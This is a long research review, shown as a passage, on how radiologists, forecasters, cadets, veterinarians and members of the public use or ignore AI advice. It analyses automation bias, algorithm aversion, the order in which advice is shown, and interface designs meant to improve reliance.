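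Agarwal and colleagues report that other researchers reanalysed the data in 2024 to see who benefited from the AI. They studied 140 of the radiologists and 15 kinds of finding. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI reduced one radiologist's average error by about 1.4 points, the largest improvement, and increased another's by about 1.3, the largest decline in accuracy. These differences are substantial, since radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialism in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without AI did not predict who would benefit.

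In the reanalysis, radiologists with low unaided accuracy appeared to benefit most from AI when the same cases were used to measure both accuracy and improvement. The pattern disappeared when accuracy was measured on one set of patients and improvement on another. Using the same cases for both can create this pattern because someone who does unusually badly on a set of cases was probably unlucky as well as unskilled, and will tend to do better next time with or without AI.

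Both sets of results can be right. Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists did when the advice was wrong, while the reanalysis measured the net effect of all the advice, right and wrong. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. A novice might use it to correct 12 mistakes and copy 6 of its errors, while an expert corrects 8 mistakes and copies 2 errors. Both gain six correct answers, but the novice copies three times as many errors. The trainees who read the brain scans showed both effects, finding more aneurysms and ordering more unnecessary scans.

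The results also depend on how often the advice is wrong. In the chest X-ray data, the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' answer in 176,130 judgements and more than 80 points away in only 371. In those 371, the AI increased the radiologists' error by about 17 points on average. So very wrong predictions did mislead these radiologists, but they were too rare to change anyone's average much. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong.

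Planted errors also differ from an AI system's real ones, which often occur on ambiguous images that a radiologist might misread anyway. A researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to a clear image. That error may be easier to notice, but it can also reduce accuracy more, because the radiologist would probably have read the image correctly without it.

Finally, the experiments differed in whom they compared. The least experienced readers of the brain scans had spent no more than a year in neuroradiology. The chest X-ray experiment recruited working radiologists, and the reanalysis compared those who had more than six years' experience with the rest. If most of the protection comes from the first few years of training, that comparison could easily miss it. The smaller experiments had only a few readers in each group, so one unusual person can create or hide a difference.

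### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgement

Agarwal and colleagues also investigated why radiologists gained nothing on average from a system that was better than most of them. With the AI, the radiologists' answers moved about 18% closer to its predictions, so they were not ignoring it. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the system lacked, also improved their accuracy. An ideal combination of the system's predictions and the radiologists' own judgements would have been more accurate than either alone.

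The researchers compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. They worked with odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4, and estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{strength of the AI evidence}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they did not. For an ideal decision-maker, *b* and *d* are both 1. The researchers estimated that *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

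Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely in patients who have the condition as in patients who don't. If the two judgements are independent, the correct probability is 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would give about 30%.

Giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its benefit, but it would not by itself make radiologists perform worse than they did alone. Their second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives a probability of 30%. On its own, that is a reason to be more suspicious. But if the radiologist already finds the X-ray highly suspicious, they should expect the AI to give a much higher figure, so 30% is a reason to be less suspicious. A radiologist who treats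 the two judgements as independent would become more suspicious instead.

This helps to explain why the AI improved the radiologists' answers when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened them when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI more weight than one's own judgement. These radiologists typically gave it less, but they still followed it in some cases where they should not have.

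The finding also casts doubt on Dratsch's proposed remedy of showing users the probability of each output, which appeared in an article by RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the mammogram experiment. The chest X-ray system did show probabilities, and the radiologists had studied 50 examples of its output before they began, but they still used the predictions badly. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists learn to use them better, most cases would be best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it.

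### A randomised trial in breast screening

Sweden has tested AI in ordinary breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

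| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening with AI took 44% less reading work.

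Sensitivity rose mainly because radiologists with AI found more cancers at screening. They found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers were detected.

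For a health service choosing between these two ways of screening, the comparison is far more useful than an experiment with planted errors. It used a real tool on a normal population, and its results already include any cancers that radiologists missed because they trusted the AI. Any automation bias was too small to cancel the gain in detection, and the AI's marks did not lead radiologists to recall a larger share of healthy women.

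But the trial cannot show how often radiologists followed the AI's mistakes. The gain of 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women could mean that they found 1.4 more and missed none they would have caught alone, or that they found 1.8 more and missed 0.4. The Nottingham experiment makes some such misses plausible. To count them, researchers could ask radiologists to reread, without AI, the earlier mammograms of women in the AI group who developed interval cancers. Because the AI's risk score sent some mammograms to only one radiologist, they would also have to separate cancers that a radiologist dismissed because the AI had not marked them from those that a second radiologist would have caught.

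## Forecasters, officer cadets and the public: expertise outside medicine

Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners in some experiments, but years of experience did not predict who gained from AI overall. Research outside medicine helps to explain this, because "expertise" can mean several things. Researchers disagree about whether people with no expertise trust an algorithm less or more than they trust a person.

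### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments in which students and online workers forecast real outcomes. In three, participants read details from the applications of past business students and predicted how each had ranked in the class. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. Before the main task, some participants saw the results of the model's forecasts, some saw those of a human's, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. In four of the experiments, that human was the participant.

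The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. Human errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though most of those who saw both sets of results had seen it do better. The effect was not always large. In the biggest experiment, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen its results chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

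Seeing the model's results made people more realistic about its accuracy. In the first experiment, people who had seen no results guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while people who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%. Judging by the bonuses the model would have earned, the true figure was about 18%. But people's own forecasts came that close only about 14% of the time, so their mistake was to replace the model's forecasts with less accurate ones. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that people react this way because they expect too much of algorithms at first and doubt that an algorithm can learn from its errors.

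Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They gave people identical advice, labelled as coming either from other people or from an algorithm. Both labels were truthful because the advice was an average of other people's estimates.

| Task | Weight of advice labelled "algorithm" | Weight of advice labelled as coming from people |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
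| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model, or had no preference, before they saw its results. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is also a preference for one's own judgement over anyone else's. When Logg's team repeated the airline task without showing past results, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

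How participants could use the advice may matter too. Dietvorst's participants had to accept or reject the model outright, while Logg's could move their estimates part of the way towards the advice. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst's team found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites evidence for another explanation, that the way researchers describe the human and the algorithm changes how competent each seems.

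People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still make far too little use of it. In another of Logg's experiments, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway towards the single person's estimate and almost all the way towards the algorithm's.

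### Professionals who make forecasts

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online participants with 70 national security professionals, most of them employees or contractors of the US government. Everyone guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. They then saw advice labelled as human or algorithmic and could revise their answers.

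The online participants again gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an "algorithm". The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, so they showed a general resistance to advice rather than algorithm aversion. This resistance appeared to make their forecasts less accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate with "human" advice, but the online participants were more accurate than the professionals with "algorithmic" advice.

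The evidence for this drawback is limited, because it comes from three events and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. The researchers used the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla deliveries | 20% | No | 0.08 |
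| Sanctions over a cyber attack | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| Britain begins to leave the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice averaged 0.68, worse than answering 50% to every question. With a different set of events, the professionals might have done better by ignoring it. They were also not full-time forecasters. They rated how often they made forecasts at work at an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the online participants. However, the finding has some support from a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and performed worse.

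Overconfidence is the obvious explanation, but professionals may also ignore good advice to protect their jobs. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which workers override an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, perhaps knowingly, because an employer has little reason to keep someone who always agrees with the algorithm. This does not easily explain Logg's result, since the professionals were answering a research survey, not reporting to an employer, though they may have brought the habit from work.

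### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military identification task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by checking the shape of its wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they saw each aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds. After most of their answers, they received a recommendation from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

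Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI from two quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience of programming and AI applications. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. They interpreted the pattern as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

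The decline at the top of the index is uncertain. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was almost 0.9, so the estimate of 16% depends on a fitted curve and relatively few people. A changed answer is also not necessarily a mistake. Better evidence that knowledge of AI helps comes from participants who had done badly during practice. As their background in AI increased, the share of their changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

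Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, and those who got every round right did so 18% of the time. Skilled people had good reason to keep their answers, because the advice was right only half the time, at random, and so contained no useful information. Someone who was right in 80% of cases would also be right in 80% of their disagreements with the adviser. Participants did not know the advice was random, but those who could recognise the aircraft had less need of it.

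In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
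| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer after wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same error as a share of wrong AI advice only (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after right AI advice, as a share of all AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues call the last row "algorithm aversion" and conclude that the cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept good advice. In this report's terms, the last row would be under-reliance, because it does not compare an algorithm with a person.

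But the last row probably does not measure reluctance, because most of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the correct answer. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis contains 516 rounds, which suggests that it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

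A rough correction is possible if we assume that half the AI advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as in practice. On those assumptions, when the advice was wrong, the cadets abandoned about a tenth of their right answers and the public about a third. When it was right, the cadets corrected about half of their wrong answers and the public about a fifth. These estimates could change considerably if either assumption is wrong, but they suggest that the cadets were better at using good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

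The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing. The public changed theirs about equally often in both conditions (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. Neither group treated human and AI advisers very differently.

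It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. The cadets knew more about AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. But the difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI, attitudes to it, practice scores, age and sex, and none of those factors predicted who followed wrong advice. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so skill could still explain part of the gap. The groups also differed in that the cadets were at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries and had taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

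### Three meanings of expertise

These studies use "expertise" and related words for three things. Skill at the task is the ability to reach the right answer without help. Knowledge of AI means understanding how such systems work and when they fail. Professional confidence is the trust people have in their own judgement because of their job or rank, whether or not their skill justifies it. An experienced intelligence analyst may have high confidence, moderate forecasting skill and little knowledge of AI.

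Skill matters partly because it lets people notice errors. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals to people with and without university training in entomology. A simulated AI system named each animal but was right only 47.5% of the time. Nobody told participants which names were wrong. The novices trusted the system too much whether its errors came first or last. Trained participants who saw the correct answers first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first distrusted the system throughout, even though it later became accurate. Dietvorst's participants were not experts, but they lost confidence because the researchers showed them the true outcomes. Such feedback is often slow or absent in ordinary work, so a novice may never discover that the system is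 unreliable.

Nourani and colleagues measured trust, not decisions, so their experiment does not show whether trained people would have made better use of the system's correct answers. The other studies also have gaps.

| Study | Skill at the task | Knowledge of AI | Professional confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Accuracy of forecasts | Not measured | No professionals, but participants rated confidence in their own forecasts |
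| Logg and colleagues, professionals | Frequency of forecasting at work, and accuracy after advice | Certainty about what an algorithm is | Inferred from how little they used advice |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Practice score | Quiz, exposure and experience | Not measured; practice score stood in for self-confidence |
| Kahn and colleagues | Practice score | Quiz, exposure and experience | Not measured |
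| Nourani and colleagues | University training in entomology | Not compared | Not measured |

The three can push reliance in different directions. A skilled person should ignore more advice, because more of the advice that contradicts them will be wrong. A confident person ignores more advice whether it is wrong or right. Knowledge of AI ought to help people judge when a system deserves trust, but the evidence for this is mixed. It was associated with better use of advice among the weaker participants in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, but it did not predict who followed wrong advice in the comparison with cadets. (Researchers have tested AI training more directly with physicians using chatbots.)

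No study here separates skill from confidence. Horowitz and Kahn treat a high practice score as a sign of self-confidence, but people with high scores also had better reason to keep their answers. Logg's professionals may have been overconfident, or may have thought a bare number from an unknown source was not worth much. To separate the two, researchers would need to measure people's actual accuracy and how accurate they think they are, then vary the quality of the advice.

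### Are online participants the problem?

Many participants in this research are online workers who earn small sums for completing tasks and have little reason to check advice carefully. If they accept it to finish sooner, some of the automation bias found in these studies may result from how researchers recruit.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found some support for this objection. They reviewed research on AI systems that help people analyse data, often by explaining their recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of those that found it recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them about matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people with relevant expertise but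 gave them tasks unlike their work. Three studies of experts doing their own kind of task found much weaker bias, and all four that found none were also of this type. (These categories add up to ten studies with bias, so the counts are approximate.)

The pattern is suggestive, but the studies differed in other ways. Most of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something they can check. Experts doing familiar work are more skilled as well as more motivated, so their resistance to wrong advice does not show that motivation is the cause. A better test would give online workers and experts the same task and vary how much each stood to gain from a correct answer.

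In the aircraft experiments, members of the public scored 52% during practice, when guessing would give 50%, even though they had a guide to the aircraft and no time limit. Many had either not understood the task or not tried hard. People who are guessing lose nothing by following an adviser, and an observer cannot distinguish this from excessive trust in a machine. The cadets received only a little course credit, but they may have taken a military exercise more seriously, which could explain some of their advantage.

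However, lack of effort does not always increase reliance. Keeping an answer is as easy as changing it, and Logg's online participants moved less than halfway towards advice that was within a pound of the correct weight. Lack of effort also does not easily explain the errors of professionals working in their own field, such as the airline pilots who obeyed a false fire warning and the breast-screening readers misled by a commercial AI tool.

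## Veterinary radiologists: AI advice before or after a first judgement

The radiologists in the brain-scan experiment looked at the software's marks before the original scan. If they had recorded their own diagnosis first and then compared it with the software's, they could not have copied an answer they had not yet seen. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested both orders with professional radiologists and found that the human-first order also has a drawback, because people who have recorded an answer rarely change it, even when the AI system is right.

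### X-rays of 40 dogs

Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's advice before making a first judgement (AI-first) and eight saw it afterwards (human-first). Both groups had a median of nine years' experience. The AI system, which Mars was considering for everyday use, gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or more. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as truly present if it had been identified by at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who labelled the image earlier.

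| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that the radiologist marked as present | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |

The first and last rows are hard to interpret because most findings were absent. The AI flagged only 11% of all findings, so a radiologist who marked everything as absent would have agreed with it 89% of the time and been 93% accurate, better than either group. The roughly 145 flagged findings are more informative. The difference of six percentage points means that each AI-first radiologist marked about nine more of them as present.

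The red triangles allow a more precise test. Confidence levels of 59% and 61% represent almost the same evidence, but only the second produces a triangle. If radiologists mark findings as present much more often just above 60% than just below it, the triangle itself is probably influencing them. Fogliato and colleagues therefore plotted how often radiologists marked a finding as present against the AI's confidence, and estimated the jump at 60%. It was 24 percentage points for the AI-first group and 11 percentage points for the human-first group.

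The human-first group showed a jump even though they made their diagnoses before they saw a triangle. Their revisions explain only part of it. After seeing the AI's output, they added 47 flagged findings they had missed, about 4% of all the flagged findings they assessed. The rest probably comes from the images, since findings just above the threshold may have been easier to see than those just below. Both groups saw the same images, so the 13-point difference between their jumps is a better estimate of the triangle's influence than the full 24 points.

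### Why the first diagnosis stuck

Human-first radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that had initially conflicted with the AI. Revising many more would have made them more accurate. A finding is either present or absent, so when a radiologist and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The group's final diagnoses differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was 94% accurate against the group's 90%, so the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. Because the radiologists revised so few diagnoses, their final diagnoses were nearly the same as they would have been without AI.

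Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people resist reopening a finished diagnosis because they would have to stop, reassess the image and perhaps reverse a decision. The human-first radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output and found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. They were also less likely to say it made them faster, although both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average.

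AI-first radiologists sometimes marked findings that the AI had not flagged, and they wanted a colleague's opinion on 11% of these, compared with 6% in the human-first group. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. The AI-first radiologists may have treated disagreement with the AI as a reason to doubt themselves, which is a sensible use of a second source. But these percentages are uncertain, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

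### What each order protects

Fogliato and colleagues compared the workflows when the AI was right and when it was wrong, using the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least.

| AI output | Accuracy, AI-first | Accuracy, human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong | 62% | 66% |

Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice made radiologists less likely to adopt the AI's errors, but also less likely to correct their own. Radiologists who saw the advice first were two points more accurate than the others when the AI was right and four points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences are accurate, showing the advice first is the better workflow whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right far more often than that, which fits the AI-first group's slightly higher overall accuracy.

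That calculation treats every error as equally serious. For critical findings, the order of advice and judgement made little difference. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the AI-first group marked it as present 67% of the time and the human-first group 65%. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined the critical findings more carefully, but Fogliato and colleagues chose this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs a separate test.

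The experiment was also small. Before analysing the data, the researchers estimated only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI. They used a 10% significance level, twice the usual 5%, and the difference for flagged findings (p = 0.07) would have failed the stricter test. The evidence for a difference between the jumps at the threshold is stronger (p < 0.01). The differences in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. The radiologists had only one image per dog and no medical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

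### Interfaces that make people think first

A human-first workflow is one form of cognitive forcing, in which an interface interrupts quick, intuitive decisions to make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three forms in *To Trust or to Think*. In one, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

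The 199 participants, recruited online, had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested and explained replacements, but it missed the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the questions. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion immediately, sometimes with a warning when its confidence was low. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to remove.

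| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With cognitive forcing, people followed 48% of wrong suggestions, compared with 64% when the suggestion appeared immediately, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the table implies that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% with immediate suggestions to about 67% with forcing. As with the radiologists, people who resisted more bad advice also seem to have used less good advice.

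The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the benefit may come from having time to think, and recording a first answer may add nothing. People also found these interfaces more complex, and tended to give lower ratings to the designs with which they did best when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share of answers that gave both the right ingredient to remove and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effort and from 3% to 6% among the others. But the share that gave the right ingredient to remove rose by similar amounts in the two groups, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

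Another approach is to withhold the recommendation altogether. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, while others saw evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. Those who saw no prediction made better decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong, though they were slightly more likely to go against it when it was right.

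### Experiments in which order mattered little

In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, online participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw an algorithm's prediction at once and others only after making their own. The researchers found no clear anchoring and no difference in accuracy. But when Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that, by their measure, people who predicted first relied on the algorithm more appropriately. In a similar 2019 experiment, Green and Chen found that making a first prediction improved accuracy only marginally.

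Order also had no clear overall effect on doctors using a chatbot. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reported results from 70 American clinicians who diagnosed written cases. They scored 85% when the chatbot gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points in favour of the clinician going first to 7.6 points in favour of the chatbot going first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so a modest effect remains possible. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most for treatment, clinicians who saw the chatbot's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

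The trial also showed that a clinician's first judgement can anchor a system that reads it. Human-first clinicians pasted their own diagnoses into the chatbot with the case. Although the chatbot was instructed to analyse the case independently, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 human-first cases, compared with 3% of 29 matching AI-first cases. The clinician may then take this agreement as confirmation. A simple remedy is to have the system produce its answer before it receives the clinician's, and reveal it only after the clinician has answered.

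People sometimes overrule an opinion they see first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists reviewed mammogram readings made by an AI system or by another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

If people copy errors in advice they see before judging a case and ignore advice they see afterwards, an organisation could avoid showing them the advice at all. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice.

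Berger and colleagues simulated this arrangement with existing data from ten sources, including skin-cancer diagnosis, the detection of fake videos and predictions of rearrest. In all ten, the arrangement was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The person's initial judgement conflicted with the AI's in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of those 34 and wrong in 13.

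| Who resolved the disagreement | Sided with the AI when it was right | Rejected the AI when it was wrong | Correct answers in the 34 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% | about 17.5 |
| A second person, without the advice | 71% | 47% | about 21 |

The last column follows from the other figures. The second person does worse when the AI is wrong, probably because cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too. But the AI is right in most disagreements, and someone with no earlier answer to defend sides with it twice as often when it is right.

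The comparison somewhat favours the new arrangement, because it uses a second person's judgement in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the source. By the same averages, accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would also give 21 correct answers, with no second person. The case for a tiebreaker is therefore stronger where human and AI errors overlap less, or where an organisation needs a person to back each decision, for instance to meet legal oversight duties.

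### Errors early or late in a series

The timing of a system's mistakes can also affect trust. In the insect experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people trained in entomology distrusted the system throughout if they saw all 21 of its errors before its 19 correct names. Of these 27 people, 11 later wrote that they did not trust the system at all. Five said their trust had fallen over time, although all or nearly all the names in the second half of the series were correct. Only eight reported a slight increase in trust.

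The system was wrong more than half the time, so distrusting it was reasonable. But trained people who saw the same 40 answers in the opposite order estimated its accuracy as significantly higher, which is a sign of bias.

The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and the brain-scan study began with five correct examples. Reliance in both studies may have been higher than it would have been if one of the first few suggestions had been wrong. However, Nourani's experiment used two extreme orders, while real systems usually mix right and wrong answers, so it does not show how much a single early mistake matters.

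### A summary before or after the evidence

Shopping sites and search engines often place an AI-written summary above the material it summarises. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products on five-point scales. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary either before or after four customer reviews. Each summary had a positive and a negative version, and some contradicted the reviews.

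The summary moved people's attitudes to the product by about 0.9 points in the direction it favoured when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, though this may be partly because the product descriptions had already given people a good impression, leaving less room for their ratings to rise.

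Wang and colleagues interpret the order effect as anchoring, but a simpler explanation is that people can learn a lot from the reviews after reading a summary and little from a summary after reading the reviews. The main analysis measured how far ratings moved after each source. A stronger test of anchoring would compare the final ratings of people who had read the same material in opposite orders.

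People also underestimated the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. A shopper who says they ignore the summary may be mistaken. However, the purchases were imaginary. The researchers also created the opposing summaries by reversing the judgements in real ones, so some were more one-sided than those a shopper would normally see.

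Placement mattered less in a larger experiment with search results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on debated health topics. Most pages had an AI summary at the top or in the middle. Summaries at the top shifted attitudes by only 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than those in the middle, and placement had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. These participants could see the whole page and read it in any order, while Wang's had to finish one source before seeing the next.

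### One case after another

The previous case can also affect a judgement, even when the two are unrelated. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites evidence that court and loan decisions tend to be the opposite of the previous one. One explanation is the gambler's fallacy. An official who has just approved several applications may feel that a refusal is due. In sport, a judge's score may move towards the previous competitor's if the two performances seem alike (assimilation), or away from it if the differences stand out (contrast). In hiring, interviewers who have marked earlier candidates generously may become stricter to compensate.

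This evidence comes from people who evaluate cases without an algorithm's advice. Advice could weaken these effects by giving each case a fixed point of comparison, or it could create new ones. A radiologist who has just dismissed three false alarms from the AI may dismiss its next alert too quickly, and one who has just missed a cancer that the AI found may accept its next alert without checking.

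None of the experiments with algorithmic advice described here tested such effects from one case to the next. Fogliato and colleagues showed the X-rays to each radiologist in a different random order. This stops carry-over from systematically affecting particular images more than others, but does not measure it. Nourani and colleagues came closest, but they asked about trust only after every five images and did not record decisions. A direct test would give people the same case with the same advice and vary only whether the system had been right or wrong on the previous case.

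## Pathologists: agreement with a first guess, and time limits

People are reluctant to change an answer they have recorded, but how they treat advice also depends on how close it is to what they already think. Advice that nearly matches a first guess is easy to accept, even when both are wrong. Time pressure could make this worse by leaving less time to check.

### Estimating tumour cells

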